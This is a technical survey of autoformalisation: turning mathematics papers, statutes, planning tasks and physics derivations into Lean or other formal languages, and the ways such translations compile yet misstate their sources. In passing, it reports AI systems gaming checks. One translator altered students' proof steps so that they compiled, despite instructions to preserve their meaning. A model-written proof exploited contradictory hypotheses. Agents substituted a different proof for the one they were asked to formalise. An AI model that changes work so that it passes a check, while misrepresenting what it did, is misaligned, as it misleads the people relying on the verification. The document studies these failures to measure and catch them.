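All these projects start from a large shared library. Bai and colleagues had to extend one such library, Mathlib, before they could formalise papers in one field. Liehr and colleagues' instructions for beginners are for papers of less than 150 pages that are self-contained apart from Mathlib. Before an engineer could formalise the requirements for a brake, someone would have to write agreed formal definitions of terms such as "stopping distance" and "fault".

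The source text also has to be precise, or at least leave only gaps that a knowledgeable reader can fill. Language models know so much mathematics that they can often fill these gaps without help. Claude Opus 5 proved 204 theorems when Arnal and colleagues gave it the textbook, and 200 when they gave it only the formal statement and definitions. One of the textbooks omits two factors of ½ from a formula, and AutoformBench's formal statement restores them, because the surrounding mathematics determines what the formula should be. General knowledge would not help an agent in the same way with a private contract, whose terms are whatever the parties agreed. Even in mathematics, a person has to resolve some ambiguities. In Blanchet's *PaperFormalizer* (2026), the agents stop and ask the paper's author whenever a statement has more than one reading.

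Agents depend on a checker fast enough to let them retry many times. Arnal and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 230 theorems, with one attempt at each and no access to Lean. It proved 6, compared with 163 when it could run Lean and revise its work. In a test with 72 theorems, the same model kept its other tools but lost both ways of running Lean, and its score fell from 43 or 44 to 4.

A solver could check a set of tax rules for contradictions just as quickly, but an agent would also need some correctly calculated tax bills to test whether the rules give the right amounts.

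## How a proof can pass the check and still misstate the text

Lean accepts a mistranslation if it compiles and somebody can prove it. *FormalRx* (2026) sorts errors in formal statements into 28 categories, but four broader ones are enough for most purposes: the statement can be weaker than the original, be stronger than it, rest on contradictory assumptions, or use a wrong definition. Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the proof in the text.

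### Weaker and stronger statements

Mohammad and Sheikh give three Lean versions of the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints.) In the faithful version, the assumptions are that K is compact and non-empty and that f is continuous on K. The conclusion is that there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

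The second version swaps the last two conditions, so it becomes "for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is true of any function, because x can be y itself. The statement is much weaker than the theorem, and Lean accepts a trivial proof of it.

The third version omits the assumption that K is non-empty. Dropping an assumption makes a theorem stronger, but this theorem becomes false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. The English sentence also omits the assumption, because mathematicians take it for granted.

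All three versions pass Lean's type checker. Someone will probably notice the false one when nobody can prove it, but a proof of the weak one looks like a success. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a weak version of a 1983 Olympiad problem. Contestants had to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. One widely used Lean version includes only the inequality.

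### Contradictory assumptions and wrong definitions

Lecture slides from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, give a short example of contradictory assumptions. The claim is that every prime greater than 2 is odd. The Lean theorem assumes that p is prime and that p = 4, then concludes that p is odd. No number meets both assumptions, so the theorem is easy to prove but establishes nothing about primes.

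Real cases are harder to spot. CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, included a problem about an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. The translator expressed "minimal" by assuming that no natural number smaller than N is a period. The assumption should have excluded 0, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Lean therefore counts 0 as a period, and the assumption can never hold. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a model-written proof that derives the contradiction in a few lines and concludes the theorem from it, without any reasoning about words.

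*Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of research problems in Lean run largely from Google DeepMind, once had a faulty definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients. It required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd, but in Lean the coefficients above a polynomial's degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials was vacuously true.

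Lean's arithmetic can also change what a statement means. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A problem in the benchmark FormalMath requires a proof that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true, because b = a + 2 always works. The Lean version is false, however, because b² − 4b comes out as 0 for every b from 1 to 4. The second formula therefore never gives 2, although the first does when a = 1.

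*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the collection, classifies 291 mistranslations that contributors have corrected. In 252 of them (87%), the source was accurate and explicit, but the translator got it wrong. In 23, the source relied on an unstated convention, such as that a question applies only to sufficiently large numbers. The other 16 came from errors in the source.

### A correct proof in place of a wrong one

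Bastounis and colleagues point out that people use "autoformalisation" for two tasks. In one, the theorem already has a faithful Lean statement, and a model has to turn the written proof into a Lean proof that compiles. In the other, the model has to translate everything in the text, including the arguments. They use a cubic polynomial to show that success at the first task is no evidence that the written proof is right.

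The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. According to the written proof, p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are non-negative. Both steps are wrong. The product (x − 1)(x + 1)² expands to x³ + x² − x − 1, not p(x), and x − 1 is negative whenever x < 1.

Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. Astra worked out the correct multiplicities, which give p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x ≥ −1, so the theorem follows. Lean accepted this proof, but that did not confirm the written argument.

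If an agent keeps revising until its code compiles, it can succeed with a bad proof only by replacing it with a different one. That is fine for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to check the argument. *LeanSide* (2026) reports on a system that translates the individual steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip that caused Lean to reject the step, such as leaving out a transpose so that the sizes of two matrices no longer matched. The system corrected the slip to make the code compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

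### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues also compared parts of the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI released in September 2026 as a written paper with a Lean formalisation.

One of the lemmas involves an operator N, which measures how a function changes in a fixed direction. The lemma takes a smooth function F and bounds the function N⁻¹F, from which N produces F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value reached by a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r. The two bounds are:

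- **Paper:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- **Lean:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that depend on m but not on F. The paper controls m derivatives of N⁻¹F using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version needs m + 5, so the Lean bound is weaker. The extra derivative is needed because the two proofs control F's frequencies with different infinite series. Elsewhere, the Lean version of a bound on the pressure contains a quantity that is not in the paper's version, and the Lean code proves the bound by a different argument.

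Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The formal statement is also unusually trustworthy. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took it from that collection, where others had written and vetted it, and changed only details such as notation and imports.

The comparison undermines the idea that Lean has checked the paper. A mathematician who cites the lemma with m + 4 derivatives can rely only on the written proof, which Avigad and colleagues call "mostly incomprehensible". They add that many of the written proofs in OpenAI's later release of mathematical results differ from their formal counterparts, sometimes significantly.

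AI can at least help find such differences. When the researchers asked Astra about the lemma, it identified the extra derivative in under three and a half minutes. They write that confirming the discrepancies by hand was "delicate and highly time consuming".

### An argument that no translator can always be right

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". The argument runs as follows.

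1. A definition can fail to define anything. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial equation in n and at least nine other unknowns, and defines s as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(s + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every n, neither s nor r exists.
2. When r does not exist, the remark has no faithful translation, and a trustworthy translator has to decline.
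3. A trustworthy translator that always gives an answer must therefore determine, for every such equation, whether s exists.
4. No program can do this. For any computer program, there is an equation of this kind that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. Asking whether s exists then amounts to asking whether the program runs forever on at least one input. This is harder than the halting problem, the question whether a program stops on one given input, which Turing proved that no program can always answer.
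5. Definitions with more alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" lead to still harder questions, without limit.

A compile check does not help with such definitions. The equation x + y = n always has a solution (x = n and y = 0), so s does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets s = 0 and r = 1 without an error, and Lean accepts the remark about r.

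This result rules out a translator that handles every possible text and always answers correctly. It doesn't apply to one that may reply that it doesn't know, as Bastounis and colleagues recognise, but they leave the design of such translators to later papers. Human translators face the same difficulty with these definitions, and a sensible one would ask the textbook's author why s exists. Worst-case results of this kind also don't prevent success in particular cases. For example, DeepMind's agents verified Signal's code even though the halting problem is undecidable.

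The mistranslations in the Navier–Stokes formalisation also did not involve undecidable questions. A translator can copy m + 4 correctly without solving the halting problem, and Astra could have reported that the factorisation of the cubic was wrong. The theorem does not estimate how often a translator will make mistakes on ordinary texts, so researchers have to measure the error rate.

### Expert review

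Experts can measure this most directly by comparing each formal statement with its source. Results vary widely. In Paper2Lean, reviewers judged about 96% of the items from 20 optimisation papers faithful, whereas in a pilot study by Mohammad and Sheikh, 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the original meaning.

In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations. It had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues recount that one Lean user then examined a book in which Meta reported having formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another user looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the results proved seemed to be exactly those already in Mathlib. These were comments in an online discussion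 rather than a systematic review, but they show how misleading a count of compiled statements can be.

Reviewers can train for this work. Liehr and colleagues describe a game they played with other mathematicians, in which a language model produces one correct Lean version of a theorem and one with a subtle error. The players identify the correct version and find the error in the other.

### Proving a translation equivalent to a reference

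Expert review is slow, so researchers often compare a translation with a formal statement they already trust. AlphaProof's developers did this to select training examples for their translator. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a standard measure called BEq, short for bidirectional extended definitional equivalence. BEq counts two statements as equivalent if Lean can derive each from the other by simple means.

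A test that counts two statements as equivalent when each can be derived from the other must restrict those derivations to simple means. Bastounis and colleagues mention a translator that renders "odd" as "prime" and so turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both statements are true, so a powerful prover could prove either one without using the other, and could therefore derive each from the other without showing that they mean the same thing. BEq allows only eleven basic tactics and requires the proof of one statement to use the other.

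One of Liu and colleagues' examples is the theorem that a finite group with an even number of elements contains an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. One Lean version assumes that the number of elements is even, and the other assumes that it leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. To derive the second version from the first, a language model proposes showing that a number with remainder 0 is even and then applying the first version. If the reverse derivation also works, the two versions are equivalent.

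Liu and colleagues tested BEq on 200 well-formed machine translations, of which experts had judged only 70 equivalent to the reference statements. BEq recognised 51 of these 70 and accepted none of the other 130. A majority vote among 16 judgements by DeepSeek-V2.5, a language model from 2024, recognised 60 but also accepted 25 wrong translations. So a BEq score is best read as a lower bound on the number of correct translations.

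Besides a correct reference, the method needs the two statements to share a vocabulary. In the example, both versions take the definition of a group from Mathlib. But two formal versions of a tax statute might define "income" differently, and someone would have to relate the two definitions before using the method.

### Errors in the references

The reference statements themselves have often been wrong. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems in miniF2F differed. When AI systems had to translate the problems before proving them, the best accuracy was 40% on the original benchmark and 70% on a corrected version. The audit is now mainly of historical interest, because provers routinely solve over 99% of miniF2F.

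Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited miniF2F and four other benchmarks with automatic checkers, which search for problems such as contradictory assumptions and unguarded division by zero. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same benchmark separately. They proved that something was wrong in 398 cases. Half of these were in ProverBench, whose files declared 199 axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

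Such errors can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had been impossible to prove as stated. Two provers had solved none of them. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

Newer collections are better but still contain errors. An audit of 100 problems from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 unfaithful statements. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than the original.

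Human review misses some of these errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers formalised theorems from 50 papers by hand and reviewed the results. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for mistakes, and checked the findings themselves. This confirmed errors in the formal versions of 11 theorems. Another seven theorems were false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

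## Choosing a formal language and defining its vocabulary

Outside mathematics, there is no default formal language and library like Lean and Mathlib, so anyone formalising a text must first choose a language and define its vocabulary. Either decision can change the answers obtained from the finished formal model.

Mensfelt and colleagues propose two criteria for choosing a language. It must represent all the relevant information in the source, and tools must exist that can verify the properties of interest with a reasonable amount of computation. These criteria often conflict, because software can settle fewer questions without human help when the language is more expressive. The table compares six options in their basic forms, though most have extensions that add some of the missing features.

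| Language | What it can express | What software can settle automatically | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | almost any mathematical definition or theorem | whether a given proof is valid | a guaranteed way to find the proof |
| First-order logic with an SMT solver | statements about individual things, with arithmetic | whether formulas can all be true together, if they use only simple arithmetic and avoid "for every" | built-in notions of time and of exceptions |
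| Temporal logic | what holds always, eventually or until some event | whether every run of a finite model obeys a formula | exact durations and physical quantities |
| Rule languages with exceptions (Prolog, or Catala for legislation) | general rules and the exceptions that override them | what follows from the facts of one case | usually, claims about all possible cases |
| Planning languages | a starting state, a goal, and actions with their conditions and effects | whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal, given enough time | uncertainty, durations and quantities |
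| Differential-equation models | how quantities change continuously | approximately what happens from given starting values | obligations and permissions |

The choice of language can change the result of the museum's entry rule. Suppose the ticket desk knows only that a visitor is eight years old. In first-order logic, formula A does not determine whether she enters free, because she may have come with a school group. Prolog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so the same rule in Prolog lets her in free. That is sensible only if school groups always announce themselves at the desk.

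Some texts need more than one formal language. A requirement that a car must stop within 40 metres of the driver pressing the brake combines an obligation with physics. Basic temporal logic can express that the car must eventually stop, but not how far it may travel first. An equation of motion gives a stopping distance of 25 metres for a car travelling at 20 metres per second and slowing by 8 metres per second each second, but it cannot express that the car must stop.

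How well a language model can write the formal language also matters. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) compared four formal languages on logical reasoning tasks and found that some translation errors occurred in only one of them. Results varied most with small models, perhaps because some of the languages were scarce in their training data. Specialised languages are often scarcer still. Min, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that the most comprehensive collection for Ivy, a language for verifying network protocols, has only 54 proofs. They suggest having models translate everything into one common language, probably Lean, and using verified software to convert the result into the specialised one. Models would then need to write only one language well, but someone would have to build and verify a converter for each of the others.

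### Deciding what counts as a vehicle

Suppose a traffic rule reads: "A vehicle must not enter a crossing while a pedestrian is on it." A translator might write the following, for every v, p, c and time t:

(Vehicle(v) ∧ Pedestrian(p, t) ∧ On(p, c, t)) → ¬Enters(v, c, t)

The formula follows the sentence closely, but its verdicts depend on the schema, the fixed list of terms that translations in a domain may use, and on what each term denotes. Here are two reasonable schemas. Both define a pedestrian as any person who is not in or on a vehicle, but they define a vehicle differently:

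- **Schema 1:** anything with a motor that carries people or goods on the road.
- **Schema 2:** anything on wheels that a person drives or rides, including a bicycle.

| Event | Schema 1 | Schema 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A car enters the crossing while a boy cycles across it | violation | no violation |
| A cyclist enters the crossing while a woman walks across it | no violation | violation |

Under Schema 1, a bicycle is not a vehicle, so the boy counts as a pedestrian and the car's driver breaks the rule. Under Schema 2, he is on a vehicle, so he is not a pedestrian and the driver does not break the rule. The verdicts are reversed for the second event. Both models contain the same formula, and a solver would find no contradiction in either.

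Someone with authority over the rule has to choose between the schemas. A statute may define "vehicle", and if it doesn't, a court may eventually have to. The engineers responsible for a brake have to decide whether "failure" includes responding half a second late.

A schema can also lack a term that the text needs. Suppose the traffic rule continues "unless a police officer waves it through", and the schema has no term for an officer's signals. If the translator drops the exception, a driver who obeys the officer breaks the formal rule. If it substitutes the nearest term, such as a green light, the formal rule allows drivers to enter whenever the light is green, even with someone on the crossing. Both versions are well formed, but the translator should instead report the missing term so that whoever maintains the schema can add it.

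When a language model writes the definitions, it can add an assumption that is not in the source. For example, it might define a pedestrian as a person on foot whom the driver can see. The formula would still match the sentence word for word, but a driver who failed to look could never break the rule. One prompt in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) instructs the model to use the same terms in its premises and rules, and not to add axioms. Using the same terms helps the parts of a translation fit together, but banning extra axioms would not exclude an assumption hidden in a definition.

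Models also omit conditions that a definition needs. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the formalisation of a logic textbook. One rule of inference allows a step from a statement about y to the same statement about everything, provided that y is arbitrary. The textbook gives this condition at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Without the condition, the rule would let one infer that if y is even, everything is even. Lean accepted the definition. The mistake was found only because an agent kept failing to prove a later theorem, and the agent could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong.

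### Planning with a supplied vocabulary and without one

Planning research offers a way to measure how well models use a schema. Its standard language, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), splits a task into two files. The domain file is in effect a schema that lists the available predicates and actions. The problem file uses those terms to describe particular objects, a starting state and a goal. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

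*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) gave models a domain file and an English description, and asked for the problem file. The tasks were to stack blocks, carry balls between rooms and paint floor tiles. To check the answers, the researchers wrote a program that turns each problem into a graph of objects and facts, fills in any goal facts left implicit, and tests whether the graph matches the reference. Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct, so most were solvable but described the wrong task.

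Much of the error came from ignoring the schema. The domain files for blocks and balls did not sort objects into types, but the models kept adding them, probably because other published versions of these domains have types. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers did not count this mistake. Min and colleagues give another example of training on one vocabulary interfering with the use of another. On a geometry benchmark in Lean that does not use Mathlib's terms, a translator fine-tuned for Lean scored 0%, while the general model it was fine-tuned from scored 20.6%.

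The figures for GPT-4o are from 2024, and newer models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on samples of 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of repair. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, got 27% right, or 42% with a worked example in the prompt. GPT-5.5 got 93% right without the example and 98% with it, and Opus 4.7 got all of them right either way. Repair made little difference to the two stronger models, which were already right at least 93% of the time on the first attempt. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in everyday language. All six were right more than 92% of the time. The researchers, who work for a planning company, attribute the failures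 to ambiguous wording and limits in how the domain was represented.

The evidence is less clear for planning problems that involve time or quantities. In Rosa and colleagues' tests on such problems, 93–100% of the translations by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed every automatic check, including review by another language model, but only 7–25% matched the reference. To match, a translation needed the same objects, facts, goal and optimisation target as the reference, although names could differ, so a correct translation could fail. The same comparison had rejected 23% of Opus 4.7's translations of Planetarium problems when the model was given no example, although all of them were correct. The true success rate on the problems with time or quantities could therefore be much higher than 25%, but these tests cannot establish it.

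In all these tests, someone had already written the domain file. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had to write its own. The agent received an English description with the names of the actions, and had to invent the predicates and work out when each action is possible and what it changes. The researchers then ran the resulting plans in a simulator the agent never had access to. The plans worked for 89.6% of 106 problems in four domains, compared with at most 74.5% when language models wrote plans directly.

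In one domain, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs. The description does not mention that the arm cannot lift a ring from underneath another, and models often produced plans that tried to do so. The formal model needed this missing assumption, whereas a translator of the traffic rule should not have added one about what drivers can see. A simulator can expose the missing assumption because the physics of the rings is fixed, but it could not settle the meaning of "pedestrian" in a traffic law. A working plan also does not confirm the whole domain file, since the plan may never use the part that is wrong.

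### Formalising a whole theory

Min and colleagues argue that autoformalisation should aim at whole theories, with all the axioms, definitions, lemmas and theorems of an area in one coherent library. In their example, Euclidean geometry, the lowest layer contains undefined terms such as "point" and the axioms that govern them, the next defines angles and triangles, and a third supplies notation and supporting lemmas. People need these layers before they can state and prove the theorems they care about. The best method they cite translated 71.4% of geometry statements correctly, but people had already built all the underlying layers.

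To show how much work those layers take, they list how long human experts spent on earlier projects, including these:

| Project | Subject | Started | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Colour Theorem | mathematics | 2000 | 5 years |
| Kepler conjecture | mathematics | 2003 | 11 years |
| CompCert | a verified compiler | 2005 | ongoing |
| Odd Order Theorem | mathematics | 2006 | 6 years |
| ISA-Formal | processor designs | 2011 | 5 years |
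| Liquid Tensor Experiment | mathematics | 2020 | 1.5 years |
| Chemical physics | science | 2022 | 1 year |

AI has since made such projects much faster. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI-assisted workflow produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean on finite groups in about seven months. The code includes the Odd Order Theorem and several other major results.

Min and colleagues respond to the objection that people could split a theory into small lemmas and have agents translate them one at a time. They say this relies on Mathlib for the definitions and on experts to write a detailed plan. Armstrong's agents now write the plan themselves, which weakens the point about experts, but the point about definitions still applies to any field without a library.

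In *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*, Pan, Szegedy and colleagues (2026) had five models formalise the basic definitions of eight mathematical theories. An agent then used those definitions to try to state later results, from simple properties to research theorems, and recorded each time it had to rewrite a definition, work around it or misstate a result. When the models worked from the textbook's wording, only 40% of the sets of definitions could be used for every later result without such problems. The figure for the best models was 50%. Many of the problems appeared only in advanced results, by which time a lot of other code may depend on the faulty definition.

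With clearer wording, the average rose to 77.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1's definitions always worked. But the researchers had revised the wording with the later results in view, so the models benefited from hindsight. This supports the theory-level view, because it suggests people should consider how a definition will be used before settling on it.

Nie and colleagues found that different books and papers on finite groups use the same name for different objects. Translations that are each faithful to their own source may therefore be incompatible, which is another reason to look beyond single statements.

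This does not mean that a model should translate a whole theory at once. In Feng and colleagues' tests, which used models from the first half of 2026 and earlier, the best model matched the reference for 20.3% of individual textbook items. For whole subsections, which average nearly three items, every model scored below 10%. Three independent items, each with a 20% chance of being right, would all be right only about 1% of the time, so the drop is not evidence that larger units are harder in themselves. The checker was conservative and may have rejected some correct translations. But even with help from agents, experts took about six person-months to build the reference library, and they substantially rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems.

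Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a more practical unit is a set of definitions and a few of their basic consequences. A language model that saw only the definitions predicted whether they would work for all later statements with 65% accuracy, barely better than the 62% it would have scored by always answering yes. Its accuracy rose to 85% when it also saw formal statements of some basic properties, without proofs, but adding more advanced results did not improve it further. Stating the properties and running the check cost about 11% as much as writing the definitions.

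Outside mathematics, rules that share terms should be translated together. Min and colleagues give an example from HIPAA, the American health privacy law. One clause gives patients access to their records, another covers representatives who act on a patient's behalf, and a third covers minors. A parent's right to see a child's record depends on all three, so their translations have to use the same terms for patients and representatives. Researchers had translated parts of such documents into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, but Min and colleagues knew of no large body of policy that anyone had formalised completely.

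## Turning scientific papers into checked derivations

A theoretical physics paper has four layers: a derivation, the modelling assumptions the derivation starts from, some measured inputs, and a claim about the world. Its pages of equations can make it look much like a mathematics paper, but correct algebra doesn't guarantee that the claim is true.

### The pendulum

Suppose a weight swings on a light rod of length L without friction. If θ is the rod's angle from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity, Newton's laws give θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, where θ″ is the angular acceleration. This equation is awkward to solve, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ, which is almost the same for small angles. Solutions to the simpler equation, θ″ = −(g/L)θ, repeat after a time T = 2π√(L/g).

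| Layer | In this example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | from θ″ = −(g/L)θ to T = 2π√(L/g) | a proof assistant |
| Modelling assumptions | small swings, no friction, a rod without mass | physical judgement, or a proof that the error is small |
| Measured inputs | L = 1 metre, g = 9.81 metres per second squared | measurement |
| Claim about the world | this pendulum swings back and forth once every 2.01 seconds | timing the pendulum |

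Lean would accept the proof of the formula, because any pendulum that obeyed the simpler equation would have exactly the period T, however far it swung. But a real pendulum that swings out to 30 degrees takes about 1.7% longer, because sin θ is smaller than θ and gravity pulls the weight back less strongly than in the simpler equation. A clock designed using the formula, with a pendulum that swung that far, would lose about 25 minutes a day.

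Formalising the derivation does force its author to include the equation of motion among the theorem's hypotheses, because nobody can prove anything about the period without it. But the author need not give the reason for the equation, and nothing in θ″ = −(g/L)θ shows that it fails at 30 degrees. The author could instead start from the equation with sin θ and prove that, for swings of up to 30 degrees, the true period exceeds the formula's by less than 1.8%. This theorem is harder to prove, but it includes its range of validity. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) recommends stating approximations this way, with explicit error bounds, and notes that physicists rarely do so.

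They also advise against entering physical assumptions as Lean axioms, because incompatible axioms could undermine every later proof, whereas a hypothesis affects only the theorem that states it.

### Theorems with the physics missing

A formal theorem can use the right physical names and still contain no physics. Here is a Lean version of the pendulum result:

```lean
noncomputable def period (L g : ℝ) : ℝ :=
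  2 * Real.pi * Real.sqrt (L / g)

theorem period_formula (L g : ℝ) :
    period L g = 2 * Real.pi * Real.sqrt (L / g) := rfl
```

The first two lines define the period as 2π√(L/g), and the theorem just restates that definition, so its proof is a single word. The code never models a pendulum. In *AxQM*, Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026) give a similar example about a particle that accelerates constantly from rest. A faithful version would introduce the particle's position as a function of time, assume that its second derivative is the constant a and that the particle starts at rest from position zero, and then derive the distance ½at². Yin and colleagues think physics is especially prone to this mistake because physicists use the same words for a physical object and for the mathematics that models it.

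A formalisation can also assume the missing step as a hypothesis. Yin and colleagues found this in an existing benchmark for quantum algorithms. One task asks what phase estimation, an algorithm that runs as a circuit on quantum states, does when its input is a combination of two particular states. The Lean version assumes what the algorithm does to each state separately, without constructing the circuit, so the answer for the combination follows from linearity alone.

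AxQM is a benchmark of 1,019 Lean tasks taken from a near-complete formalisation of a standard textbook on quantum computing. Its main evidence that the definitions are right is how often the library reuses them. For instance, more than a hundred of the 479 textbook items rely on each of the Pauli matrices, so a wrong definition would have to have gone unnoticed in all those proofs. The paper acknowledges that reuse does not guarantee correctness, and its team has asked physicists and Lean experts to review the statements.

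### One physicist, two models and a compiler

Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026), in *FormalScience*, describe how one physicist used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 to formalise 200 university-level problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. The process had four steps:

1. GPT-5.1 received five model problems with solutions and five bare chains of equations. It turned each chain into a question with a worked solution. The physicist checked that the two matched and asked for changes where they didn't.
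2. One of the models translated the five solutions into Lean and revised its code in response to error messages until it compiled.
3. The physicist asked the model how well the code matched the solutions, and decided whether its answer was acceptable. If not, the model revised the code and compiled it again, for up to three rounds.
4. A script separated the problems into individual files and recompiled them, and any that failed went back for repair.

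The work took a month and cost about $50, evidently not counting the physicist's time. All 200 formalisations compiled. The compiler's feedback was essential, since only 14.5% of GPT-5.1's translations of the problem statements compiled when it had one attempt at each. But another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared the finished Lean code with the original problems and classified only 72% of the formalisations as preserving the logical content.

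Meadows and colleagues sorted the discrepancies into kinds of "drift". They consider notational collapse, in which a simpler mathematical object replaces the one the physics requires, the most severe, and found it in more than three quarters of the quantum mechanics proofs. For example, one problem uses the number operator of a quantum oscillator, N = ½(q − ip)(q + ip), where q and p represent position and momentum. The order of multiplication matters because, in suitable units, qp − pq = i. Multiplying out therefore gives N = ½(q² + p² − 1). The Lean version declares q and p to be complex numbers, for which qp − pq = 0, so the −1 disappears and Lean checks only algebra that holds for any two numbers. The missing term is the reason a quantum oscillator has some energy even in its lowest state.

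About a quarter of the problems were affected by abstraction elevation, in which a general algebraic fact replaces a calculation. One problem is to find the potential energy of a charge q at distance r from the work done in bringing it there from infinitely far away. Calculating that work requires an integral along a path, and the answer is qφ(r), where φ is the electric potential. The Lean theorem has no force, path or integral, and states only that q(φ(r) − 0) = qφ(r). In another problem, the Lean version of a derivation of Gauss's law for gravity takes the main step, the divergence theorem, as a hypothesis, so the proof only has to substitute one equation into another.

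Other departures from the original were harmless. About a third of the proofs reached the right conclusion through different steps. About a quarter stated premises that the original had left out, such as that a denominator is not zero, and Meadows and colleagues count this as an improvement.

They attribute most of the drift to missing vocabulary. Mathlib did not directly support vector calculus or Dirac notation, the standard notation for quantum states. When the right term is missing, a model may use the nearest one that compiles, as with the traffic rule whose schema has no term for a police officer's signals.

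The figure of 72% is doubtful because it rests on a single model's judgement. When Meadows and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same problems, they also used a second judge, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. GPT-4.1-mini rated 76.5% of GPT-5.1's first attempts as preserving the logic, while Qwen rated 28% that way. Both judges ranked GPT-5.1 above the other models, so they may be more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how many translations are right. GPT-4.1-mini also approved 92% of a sample from miniF2F, although Ospanov and colleagues' audit of that benchmark found discrepancies in more than half of its problems. The physicist's check adds little reassurance, since it relied on a model's account of its own code.

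GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from late 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. Libraries have improved too. AxQM's library properly defines quantum states and operators, so a translator no longer has to substitute complex numbers for them. The kinds of drift are still worth checking for, because Yin and colleagues found similar faults in a benchmark they examined in August 2026.

### Libraries for physics and chemistry

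Physlib is the largest physics library in Lean, according to its founder, Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*. It covers parts of electromagnetism, quantum field theory, string theory and quantum information. Contributors choose a starting point, as in a paper, and prove what follows from it. They do not have to derive everything from a single set of axioms for physics, and someone else can later derive their starting point from a deeper theory.

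Krippendorf and colleagues write that contributors to such projects often have to test a definition by proving that it has the expected symmetries and gives the right results in known special cases and limits. For example, a pendulum's period, defined for swings of any size, should approach 2π√(L/g) as the swings get smaller. These lemmas work like a programmer's unit tests, and AI is good at writing them.

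Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lean4Physics*, built a separate library, also called PhysLib, around a system of physical units. Length, time and mass are different types, so Lean rejects a formula that adds metres to seconds. They also wrote 200 formal problems by hand, based on textbooks and competitions, and asked models to prove them. With 16 attempts per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39.5% with the library and 7.5% without it. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 34.5% with it and 2% without. The library made a striking difference, though results from 2025 models are weak evidence of what current models can do.

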